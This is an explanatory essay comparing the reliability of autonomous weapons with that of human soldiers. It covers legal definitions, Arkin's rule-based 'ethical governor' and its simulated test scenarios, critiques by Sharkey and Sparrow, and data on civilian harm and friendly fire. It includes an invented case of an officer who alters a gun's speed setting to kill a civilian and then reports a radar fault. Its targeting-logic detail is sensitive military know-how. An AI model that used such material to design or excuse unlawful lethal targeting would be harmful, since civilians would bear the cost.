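# Military robots and human soldiers: comparing their reliability, and testing the claim that a killing was a technical error

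## What is being compared, and what the law of war asks of both

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once a person has switched it on. Navies have used simple ones, such as contact mines, for more than a century. The current debate is mostly about more capable machines: drones, armed ground vehicles and missile batteries whose software classifies what their sensors detect. The first question is whether a weapon programmed with the rules of war would kill fewer people who are not lawful targets than a soldier would in the same place. The second is how anyone could detect the lie when a person who has killed unlawfully and on purpose blames a machine failure.

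In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) asked that military robots be better than soldiers rather than perfect, and above all that they commit fewer war crimes. They pointed out that robots are free of anger, vengeance and fatigue. They took the aim of outperforming soldiers from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot the written rules forbid. Some governments make similar arguments. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions.

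In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) accepted that soldiers make deadly mistakes and commit atrocities, and thought that a machine may well outperform them under normal conditions. He worried about abnormal conditions, where a program cannot improvise as a person can. Reliability means how often a system or a person does what the task requires, in stated conditions, over a stated number of attempts. If he is right, there is no single answer to which is more reliable, because the ranking may change with the conditions.

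### Who decides what, from the mine to the learned classifier

A programmed weapon, or rule-based weapon, is one whose decision to fire follows conditions that people wrote in advance. A learned classifier is software that labels what a sensor sees by patterns learned from examples, often many thousands of images, and nobody writes those patterns down as rules. Four kinds of weapon, in rough order of how much their users leave open:

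| Weapon | What people decide | What they leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Where to lay it, how sensitive to make the fuse, sometimes how long it stays live | Only the trigger: it explodes under enough weight or contact, whoever supplies it |
| Automatic air defence: Phalanx (a radar-guided gun on warships), Patriot (a mobile missile battery on land), Aegis (a warship's combat system) | When to switch on an automatic mode, which sector to guard, what speed, height and course count as a threat, whether to halt the firing | Which incoming object fits those settings, and the moment of firing |
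| Loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds something to dive on, such as the Israeli Harpy | Where it flies, for how long, which radar signals it hunts | Which transmitter it attacks, and when |
| Drone with a learned classifier | The search area, the classes of target, the training images, how confident the software must be | What each shape in the camera picture is; in a fully autonomous mode, also whether to attack it |

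The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, counts mines, automatic guns and some loitering drones as autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that attack when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user knows the profile but not which person or object will match it.

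The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses nearly the same definition in its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but the directive does not apply to mines. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. A claim that autonomous weapons have a good record may rest on ship guns firing at missiles over open water, and would look very different if it also counted mines.

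No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. A UN expert group worked on a common description for three years, and its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The extra verb "identify" may matter, because one could argue that a mine identifies nothing. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November conference gave no mandate for a treaty because of US and Russian opposition. The US definitions are also under review. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the White House told the Pentagon in a memorandum to update the directive within 90 days.

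Scharre sorts these machines by when a person can step in. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless someone halts it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. US policy does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase did not appear in the policy when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

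The same drone can sit at different points on this scale, depending on its settings and its crew's orders. Just Security gives several cases:

- Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can run a whole mission by themselves, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call on each attack.
- In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, operators picked the target groups on their screens, and onboard software could keep a drone on course after the radio link dropped.
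- A UN report of 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.
- Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator at all.

The name of a model therefore tells an investigator rather little. The mode it was in on the day tells much more.

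Decision-support systems are a separate category. They propose or rank targets, and people approve the attack. The weapon used may be an ordinary bomb, but the software can still be the reason the wrong person died.

### Written rules on top of learned labels

A mine or a Phalanx gun can run on written rules alone because its rules refer to things that a sensor measures more or less directly, such as weight, speed and course. It is much harder to write rules that tell a tank from a tractor, or a rifle from a spade, in a camera picture, so developers train a classifier on examples and write rules that act on its labels. Few of the newer weapons that select ground targets are therefore purely rule-based. A drone that uses a classifier might follow this rule: attack if the label is "military truck", the classifier's confidence is above 90 per cent, the truck is inside the approved area, and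 no civilian label appears within 50 metres.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that this classifier confidently mislabels one civilian truck in a hundred, and that 500 civilian trucks drive alone through the area in a week. The drone would attack about five of them. The written rule would still have run correctly all 500 times, so a manufacturer could truthfully say that it worked as designed.

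Scharre wrote that autonomous systems do precisely what people programmed them to do, which makes them both dependable and brittle. Lin and colleagues had already called it outdated to believe that robots do only what we program them to do. They argued that large teams write millions of lines of code that no single person knows in full, and that if engineers could predict what a learning robot would learn, they would program it in. Scharre's point holds for each written rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels the rule receives are correct.

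Some software also keeps learning after launch. The ICRC thinks a weapon that uses such software would probably be inherently unlawful, because its user could not foresee what it would attack.

### One shooting, four causes

In an invented case, a family car drives up to a military checkpoint at dusk. A gun on a mast, linked to a radar and a camera, covers the road. Its written rule is to fire on any vehicle that passes a marker post at more than 40 km/h, or that its classifier labels as carrying a rocket launcher. The gun fires and kills the driver.

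Perhaps a part broke because water got into a connector, and the radar measured a car's speed as 70 km/h when it was 20. The rule was sensible, and the soldiers had set the gun up properly. An engineer who takes the radar apart should find the corrosion, and other guns of the same model are probably fine if their connectors are dry.

Perhaps nothing broke. The car may really have been doing 45 because the road slopes down to the post, and whoever wrote the rule assumed flat ground. Or the classifier may have mistaken a rolled carpet on the roof for a rocket launcher because its training pictures included few loaded family cars. In the first case the gun correctly executed a bad rule, and in the second it acted on bad data. This can be worse than a broken part because every gun of the type runs the same software and so has the same defect. Engineers would call this a shared fault, and Scharre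 warned that it could make large numbers of weapons fail at the same time.

People can misjudge a situation even when their equipment works properly. For example, a gun may need a sergeant's approval to fire, and its screen may correctly show a car slowing down. The sergeant could still approve the shot because she mistook the driver's raised hand for the start of a throw, a mistake she could also make when firing a rifle herself.

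Finally, there is intent. A lieutenant recognised the car, knew that the driver was a civilian and had a quarrel with him. He lowered the speed setting from 40 km/h to 10 km/h before the car reached the post. Afterwards he reported a radar fault.

The first report from the checkpoint might read much the same in all four versions. Real cases also combine causes. If the sergeant had known about the wet connector for a month, the connector's failure would be only part of the explanation. Enemy action can take more than one form. Jamming that knocks out the radar resembles a breakdown, while a false signal that the gun accepts is bad data.

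Official vocabulary does not help much here. The DoD directive defines failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended. Its list of causes includes malfunctions, coding errors, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This breadth suits engineers, who want to prevent all of these, but it is less useful to an investigator, because "the system failed" could be accurate, in the directive's sense, for both the wet connector and the sergeant.

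The directive also defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The lieutenant's killing falls outside that term, and the sergeant's arguably does too, since she meant to hit the man she hit. Comparing soldiers with machines therefore requires a wider category, the "wrongful engagement", which covers any attack on a person or object that the law protects from attack, whatever the cause.

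### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of war, matter most here, and they bind people. The ICRC stresses that commanders and fighters must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. In cases of doubt, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, presumes that a person is a civilian. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, but a utility truck is a target only while it serves the enemy's military effort, and its shape does not show who is driving. People are even harder to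 identify as lawful targets. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and another about to shoulder one, whose movements may look alike in sensor data. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, and the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call in December. The surrender example shows that the task is hard for a machine, but it does not show whether machines would make more mistakes than people, for whom the ICRC says such judgements are already complex.

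Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no ratio, and both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. A lawful attack can therefore kill civilians. If a missile hits an ammunition truck and also kills a passing driver, the engagement is not automatically wrongful, so a count of civilian deaths does not measure the error rate of either robots or soldiers. The user of an autonomous weapon must make a harder forecast than a soldier with one target in view. In the ICRC's reading, the user must consider, when activating the weapon, every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays on. The ICRC therefore demands tight limits on area, duration and number of strikes.

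The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. Attackers must choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm, give warning if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. At the checkpoint, this might mean a warning light, a barrier well ahead of the post, or a soldier with binoculars. The ICRC argues that a technical feature such as an automatic shut-off does not fulfil the duty by itself. It adds that the law may require the attacker to use another weapon if that weapon is feasible and would reduce the harm by letting a person intervene before the strike.

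Under all three duties, the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, not on what an inquiry finds later. A soldier who checked everything there was time to check and still shot a civilian has carried out a wrongful engagement, because that term describes who came under attack. The soldier has not necessarily broken the law, and an honest error is not automatically a crime, since war crimes also require a particular state of mind. The same applies to an officer who switched on a properly tested gun that then misfired. But someone who had the time and means to verify a belief and did not do so can breach the duty of precautions, even if the belief was honest and nobody wanted a civilian to die. At the checkpoint, much therefore depends on what the people there knew, or could have found out, about the connector, the slope and the driver before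 the gun fired.

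## How a rule-based weapon would decide to fire, and why it might do better than a soldier

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is probably the best-known attempt to build distinction, proportionality and precautions into a weapon's software. Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding and published it in 2009 in a technical report and a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes it as a bolt-on component. Another program, the behavioural controller, proposes the robot's next action, and the governor can stop the proposal before it reaches the weapon. The governor does not look for targets itself.

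### The rules and their notation

Arkin writes one possible action of the robot as ρ (the Greek letter rho), and the set of all its possible actions as P. A situation is `S_i`, where i is a number that tells situations apart. A lethal action carries two numbers: `ρ_lethal-ij` is lethal action j in situation i, such as firing a particular missile at a particular truck. The set `P_l-ethical` holds the lethal actions that the rules allow, and `P_l-unethical` holds those they forbid. For every action ρ that the robot carries out, the governor has to guarantee that

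`ρ ∉ P_l-unethical`

where ∉ means "is not a member of". If the controller proposes a forbidden shot, the governor replaces it with ø, the null response, which means that the robot does not fire, or with a permitted alternative. The rules together form the set C, and `c_k` is rule number k in that set. When the governor blocks a shot, it reports to the operator which rule was the reason.

The formula says only that the robot must never take a forbidden shot. The difficulty lies in working out which shots are forbidden, and the rules in C do that work. Each is either a prohibition or an obligation. Its record holds its legal origin, a description in ordinary language, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical form that a computer can evaluate. The prohibition on attacking cultural property has this logical form:

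`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

The rule applies when the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the robot's long-term memory for every mission, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire, go into short-term memory and change with the mission. The lieutenant who lowered the speed setting at the checkpoint would have been changing a mission rule, so the two-key requirement might not have stopped him.

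### From a sensor reading to a shot

The procedure runs only while commanders have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility. A separate program, called a responsibility adviser, handles that last condition (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*).

Sensor software assigns each object it detects a class p, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a measure λ (lambda) of how certain that class is. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ (tau) for each class. If λ for an apparent combatant is 0.80 and τ is 0.95 (invented figures), the robot is not allowed to fire, but it can move to get a better view and perhaps raise λ.

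The governor then turns the labels, the map and the mission orders into statements that are either true or false. One might be that the target is inside the "kill zone", the area where the orders permit attacks. The governor re-evaluates these statements each time the controller proposes an action. It tests the prohibitions first and blocks the shot if any applies. Then it tests the obligations, such as a requirement to engage enemy convoys, and at least one must apply.

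The governor holds fire by default and blocks even a lawful shot unless a rule requires it, whereas a soldier is often allowed to shoot at an enemy fighter without being ordered to. Holding fire by default protects civilians less well when the missing information is about them, because the logic has only the values true and false, with none for "unknown". If the map omits a clinic and the camera misses it, the statement that the target is near a medical facility never appears, and the prohibition presumably does not apply.

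A shot that passes these tests goes to the collateral damage estimator. Arkin wanted it to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths rather than merely tolerate them as a side effect. The estimator takes the most effective weapon on board and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total.

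The estimator then looks up whether the total expected harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity, which people rate from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In the prototype, level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 up to medium damage, and level 5 up to high damage. If the expected harm is too great, the estimator repeats the search with a less powerful weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

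The prototype gave a guided bomb 90 per cent effectiveness against a small convoy and a radius of 2,000 feet within which it could harm civilians. It gave a Hellfire missile 20 per cent effectiveness and a radius of 20 feet. These figures were placeholders, but they show a weakness in the search. Since the search stops at the first weapon that passes, the governor could select the bomb without evaluating the missile. The duty of precautions might require the missile, if it were effective enough.

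### Fighters at a funeral

In one of Arkin's test scenarios, an armed drone flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. In the first zone it detects enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The programmers had set the controller to propose an attack on every identified enemy, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

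| Check | What the evidence showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the software identified the target with enough certainty? | Yes, as a group of enemy soldiers | Continue |
| Prohibition: no attacks outside the mission boundaries | The group is inside the kill zone | Does not apply |
| Prohibition: no attacks on hospitals | The only hospital is in the other kill zone | Does not apply |
| Prohibition: no attacks near a cultural landmark | The group is in a cemetery, which counts as a landmark | Applies, so the governor blocks the shot |
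| Obligations and collateral damage | Not reached | None |

In Arkin's notation, the governor has mapped `ρ_lethal-ij` onto ø. The drone resumes its route and the commander receives the reason.

Even in this simple case, someone had to interpret the law. The rule's written description forbids attacks on cultural property, which protects the cemetery, while its logical form forbids firing at anyone close to such property, which also protects the fighters. A commander might welcome the stricter version, but it is a different rule, and someone also had to choose how many metres count as close.

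Arkin and his colleagues modelled the scene loosely on a real event. According to Fox News (2015), NBC broadcast an image in 2006 that it described as a drone's view of some 190 Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. NBC reported that US Army officers had wanted to attack, but that their rules of engagement barred strikes on cemeteries. If that account is right, people following a written rule reached the same result as the governor, so the case is no evidence that a machine would do better.

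In another scenario, the governor lets the drone fire. An enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, and the estimator finds a release point for a guided bomb that spares both buildings. The bomb may still kill anyone in the taxi. Arkin's group treated this as the right result because the military necessity of attacking the convoy allowed limited harm.

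All of this happened in MissionLab, a simulator from Arkin's own laboratory. His final report to the Army, Arkin (2009), *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, lists only demonstrations in that software. These checked whether the logic gave the intended answer when it received the right facts. They did not test it with a real camera on a battlefield, measure how often it made mistakes, or compare it with soldiers in the same scenes. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that accurate identification of targets was beyond the state of the art in most situations, and they assumed that someone would achieve it.

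They also planned for mistakes, with a counter that they named guilt. It rises when operators criticise the robot, or when the damage after a strike is well above the estimate. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first. The final step is

`IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ø`

where `V_guilt` is the counter's current value and `Max_guilt` is a limit that people set in advance. Here ø means that the set of permitted lethal actions is empty. The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator overrides the block and takes responsibility. One detail of the design is odd. A scaling factor can make the counter rise more slowly on missions of high military necessity, so a robot on an important mission could do more unintended harm before it disarmed.

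Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, compared this counter to a thermostat in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) and suggested the more neutral name "weapons disabler". He feared that lawmakers who read about guilt and compassion in robots would credit the machines with moral reasoning. His objection is to the wording, and the mechanism might be useful under either name.

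### Why a machine might kill fewer of the wrong people

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin wrote that he was convinced robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers can, though he did not expect them to be perfectly ethical. He started from evidence of soldiers' poor record, including a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, and gave several reasons why machines could improve on it.

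A robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure about an approaching car may fire because waiting could be fatal, while a commander can order a robot to wait and accept its loss if the car turns out to carry a bomb. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* adds that a machine has no inherent right of self-defence. This looks like Arkin's best argument, because it needs no great advance in sensors. But it holds only while the robot is the one at risk. With a squad of soldiers or a queue of families behind the gun, waiting can also get people killed. Safety alone evidently does not make people careful, either. A remotely piloted drone removes the danger to the person who fires, yet Arkin himself wrote that abuses with such drones were well documented and that distance can numb people to killing.

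Designers can also build a weapon without fear, anger or the wish to avenge a dead friend. When a Pentagon official made a similar point, Sharkey replied that the same could be said of a land mine or his washing machine. He has a point, since a mine feels no anger and still kills whoever steps on it. Leaving out emotion removes one cause of wrongful killing, possibly a large one, but it does not prevent mistaken identity or remove the emotions of the people who set the rules.

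Another of Arkin's reasons is scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect and to distort or neglect what contradicts it. He says it probably played a part when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A weapon following a written rule applies the same test to every radar reading. A learned classifier is less clearly immune to this bias, because its training examples can build in expectations.

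He expected machines to combine information from many sensors and intelligence sources far faster than a person could, and eventually to have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls. Speed would help most where the sources are independent, because combining five reports that repeat one informant's mistake only makes the mistake look better supported.

Finally, robots that work alongside soldiers could record and report violations, and Arkin thought their presence alone might deter some. He may well be right, but an unarmed robot could do the same.

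Arkin later wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that his group had taken "baby-steps" and had nothing that an army could field. He said machines would outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and mainly under what he called bounded morality, where a robot has to follow the rules only in the narrow mission it was built for. In *Counterpoint* (2015), his examples were clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Clearing rooms seems an odd choice, since a room can easily contain a family. Arkin wanted such robots to fight in wars between states rather than against insurgents, to work beside soldiers without replacing them, and to have a human override. He favoured a moratorium until research had shown whether the benefit was real.

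Not everyone accepts soldiers as the standard. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow (2016) argued that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse this by showing that others kill three. He held that the proper standard for protecting civilians is perfection, even though people seldom reach it, and that Arkin's comparison settles the matter only for those who think the number of deaths is all that counts. Arkin himself reported that 66 per cent of participants in an opinion survey from his Army project wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers.

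Sparrow's example is about blame, but a commander choosing between a patrol and a machine, either of which may kill the wrong person, has to ask which is less likely to do so. If the commander had good evidence that it was the machine, the duty of precautions would seem to favour sending it, whatever one thinks about excuses. Arkin did not have that evidence.

### Can legal rules become code?

Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system", meaning that it depends on other systems for all its information. He wrote that cameras and infrared sensors may show that something is human, but not much more. The Harpy drone can detect a radar, but it cannot distinguish one on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. Sharkey's *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) had already raised the problem of telling fighters from civilians. Arkin largely concedes the point about the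 technology of the time, but answers that more sensors and faster processing should eventually let machines identify targets better than people do.

Arkin has been closer to right than Sharkey about the speed of progress. In 2012 Sharkey thought that machines might gain limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Weapons with learned classifiers arrived much sooner, though their arrival does not show how often they identify targets correctly.

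Sharkey also objects that programmers lack a definition of a civilian that they could write as code, a problem that better cameras would not solve. He says that the 1949 Geneva Convention requires common sense, and that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Sparrow gives examples of how much depends on context. In many places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. Even if a classifier labelled the rifle and the tank correctly, an attack would still be wrongful.

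Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's movements to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do this. Arkin replies that a robot has less need to guess. It can come closer, wait, and let the other person act first, because it can risk being wrong. This is a serious reply for a slow ground robot at a gate, but a much weaker one for a drone that has a few seconds before it hits something.

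Sparrow thought the problem was much easier in restricted settings. Few civilians travel by submarine, and most tanks, artillery and combat aircraft have distinctive shapes and signatures. He wrote that machines might even prove more reliable than people in these settings, but he saw little prospect of this in cities or against insurgents. Arkin's preference for wars between states is similar, so the two disagree more about whether armies should use such weapons than about where they could work.

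Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and software already helps with that. His example is a strike near a school with 200 children, where the right choice of bomb might mean that 50 die instead of all of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, given what the attack would achieve. He considers this a qualitative and subjective judgement that only an accountable commander should make.

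Arkin's estimator does not really make that judgement either, because people make it beforehand, when they rate the target from 1 to 5 and decide how much harm each level justifies. This arguably keeps the decision in human hands, but a target's value can change within an hour. A convoy heading for a bridge matters much less once the bridge has fallen, and the robot would still use the old rating unless somebody updated it.

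Rules about surrender and injury are also easier to write than to apply. Under the governor's algorithm, if a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Sparrow points out that an unconscious soldier may look much like one lying in ambush, and that a warship that can no longer fight may have the same radar profile as one that can. He mentions the idea of "surrender beacons", transmitters that fighters would switch on to give up, but an unconscious soldier could not switch one on. Restricting the weapon to a small area does not help much with this problem. Arkin listed recognizing such people among the "profound technological challenges" still to be solved.

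Some researchers have proposed that a robot could refer doubtful cases to a person. Sparrow objects that a machine that cannot reliably answer a legal question cannot reliably detect that the question is difficult. The threshold τ only partly solves this problem. It can flag doubt about whether an object is a rifle, but it would not flag a man with a clearly visible rifle who is guarding his sheep.

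Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, groups the obstacles under three headings: rules are of very different kinds, their terms shift in meaning, and applying them takes what he calls global reasoning. In the funeral scenario, for example, the meaning shifted from "attacking cultural property" to "firing near a landmark". Proportionality is probably the clearest case of global reasoning, because almost any fact about the war might be relevant to it. Programmers can code limits on place, time and some types of military equipment fairly well. Rules that depend on a person's status or the value of an attack seem codable only if people decide the answer in advance and accept that it may go out of date.

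### Written rules over learned perception

Arkin's design did not specify how perception would produce p and λ, and today a learned classifier would usually do this. Using one brings the governor closer to practical use but makes it harder to predict. An engineer can still inspect the written rules and check every combination of true and false, but nobody can check every picture that a camera might take. Under Sparrow's definition of an autonomous weapon, some uncertainty remains about what the machine will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. He names machine learning as a leading example.

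The decision to fire depends heavily on λ. Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.95 for each of a hundred trucks, and 95 of them really are military. Its confidence is then accurate, and a commander who sets τ at 0.95 knows roughly what risk that involves. But developers can confirm this accuracy only on pictures like the ones they have. In a new country, after snowfall, or once the enemy starts painting its trucks like delivery vans, the software may keep reporting 0.95 while being right much less often. Raising τ reduces the number of doubtful shots but makes the weapon pass over more real targets, and it does not prevent errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

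*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, although sympathetic, calls parts of Arkin's architecture dated and advises readers to consider the possible moral gains rather than dwell on the design. By 2019 Arkin was working on the more general problem of how robots could reconcile the different outcomes that rival ethical theories produce (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*).

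The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and number of strikes are much simpler than the governor. A weapon can check them with a position fix, a clock and a counter, without recognising a cemetery or weighing a convoy against a taxi. The limits could be added to any classifier, however opaque. They would not make any single strike more accurate, but they would cap the damage from a shared fault because each weapon would stop after a set time or number of strikes.

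Manufacturers and armed forces seldom publish their targeting software, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far the weapons of 2025 and 2026 already contain rules of either kind. No armed force appears to have announced a weapon with anything like Arkin's full set of legal constraints.

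## Measuring how often soldiers kill the wrong people, and why

Arkin built his case for robots on soldiers' poor record, but that record is hard to quantify. A usable human baseline would be the number of wrongful engagements divided by the number of occasions on which soldiers could have fired, including those when they rightly held fire, and no army appears to publish that rate.

The soldiers' error rate depends heavily on what their mistakes are divided by. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 cars approach a checkpoint in a year and ten carry attackers. The soldiers fire on 14 cars, eight of them civilian. They are wrong in 57 per cent of shootings. They fire on eight of the 990 civilian cars, or 0.8 per cent, which is slightly better than a classifier that mislabels one civilian truck in a hundred. They also let four attackers through. A full baseline would count those errors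 too, because soldiers who never fired would have a civilian error rate of zero.

Casualty files seldom record the times when soldiers held their fire. CNA, a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, gives two examples in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. In one, a soldier at a checkpoint fired a warning flare at a car, but it kept coming. He noticed that the air was hazy and fired a second flare instead of shooting, and the driver saw it and stopped. In the other, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road, as if to bury a bomb. The crew had no urgent reason to attack, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the two were children.

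The closest thing to a baseline is CNA's calculation of the share of strikes by the international force in Afghanistan that harmed civilians. Its analysts checked this rate monthly. When it rose in January 2011, they alerted headquarters, which changed its practices, and the rate fell. The rate works well for tracking one force over time, but it leaves out every strike that someone decided against, and CNA warns that it also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation.

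### What armies publish, and what they miss

Since 2018 the Pentagon has had to tell Congress each year how many civilians US forces killed. For 2020 it admitted to 23, according to The Intercept (2021), although United Nations monitoring in Afghanistan alone suggested a figure many times higher. In the same report, the Pentagon accepted blame for 50 deaths from earlier years in 11 air strikes, most of which allied countries had carried out. For 2022 it reported that its operations had killed or injured no civilians. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, says that report came out almost a year late. NATO released monthly figures on its air strikes in Afghanistan until 2015, but Small Wars Journal describes them as increasingly inconsistent.

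Outside counts are usually much higher than the military's. Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the actions of the US-led coalition against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted to 1,437 casualties. Outside counts can also be wrong, since they depend largely on reports from local people and media. But the military often did not investigate thoroughly. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School reviewed 228 official US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015 and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16 per cent of them (The Intercept, 2020).

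The New York Times later obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the air war in the Middle East, and found in them deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In one case, the "object" the attackers had seen turned out to be a child.

### Sorting deaths by cause

CNA's analysts have examined about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, with access to operational records that outsiders rarely see. They sort the incidents by two main mechanisms. In collateral damage, the attackers hit a valid military target and also harm civilians near it. In misidentification, the attackers mistake civilians for a valid target and attack them.

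US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that nearly all the harm to civilians was collateral damage. CNA found that about half the incidents there resulted from misidentification, and that this helps explain why early efforts to reduce the harm failed. A smaller bomb may spare the neighbours, but it doesn't protect a family whose car the pilot has mistaken for a commander's.

Misidentification takes two forms. In the first, attackers mistake civilians for a threat because of how the civilians look or behave. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, mentions several cases in which soldiers shot farmers digging late at night because they assumed the farmers were planting bombs. In the second form, attackers have correct information about a real enemy but attach it to the wrong people, which CNA calls misassociation.

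Collateral damage also results mostly from failures of observation. In most of the cases CNA reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. People were inside a building where nobody had seen them, or they walked into the area at the last moment, often while a drone's operator had zoomed in on the target. In the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the military both mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children outside the frame of the video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022).

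The "about half" figure applies only to Afghanistan, and CNA gives no share for the other countries it studied. CNA's categories cover only accidental harm, so they leave out murder. Its *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* later split the causes more finely, into 12 pathways, again without reporting how often soldiers avoided each one.

Soldiers' error rates can change quickly when their instructions change. In the first half of 2005, US troops in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys, where they fired at vehicles that seemed threatening. Some drivers had mistaken a green warning laser for a signal to go. New procedures in the middle of that year greatly reduced the casualties. In Afghanistan, commanders banned warning shots after a few hit civilians. The ban led to more civilian casualties overall, because troops had lost one of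 their few ways to warn drivers. Anyone comparing robots with soldiers therefore has to specify which soldiers and which procedures they mean.

Soldiers who are out of danger do not necessarily make fewer mistakes either. According to Duck of Minerva (2014), the analyst Larry Lewis found that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by manned aircraft. People decided to fire in both cases, and the drone operators were in no danger. Commanders may have sent drones on different kinds of mission, so the figure does not prove that using drones caused the difference.

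### Friendly fire as a test of identification

Friendly fire, in which troops hit their own side, is in some ways a cleaner measure of mistaken identity. Hardly anyone does it on purpose, the victims wear uniforms, and armies count their own dead more carefully than they count foreign civilians.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire killed 35 of the 148 US service members who died in action and wounded 72 of the 467 wounded. Deseret News gives the Pentagon's breakdown of 28 incidents. Sixteen were between ground forces and killed 24 people, nine were attacks from the air that killed 11, and three caused no casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *The Particular Pain of ‘Friendly Fire’* (1991) noted that American fire also killed nine British soldiers and wounded 13. The nine died when missiles from US A-10 aircraft hit their armoured carriers.

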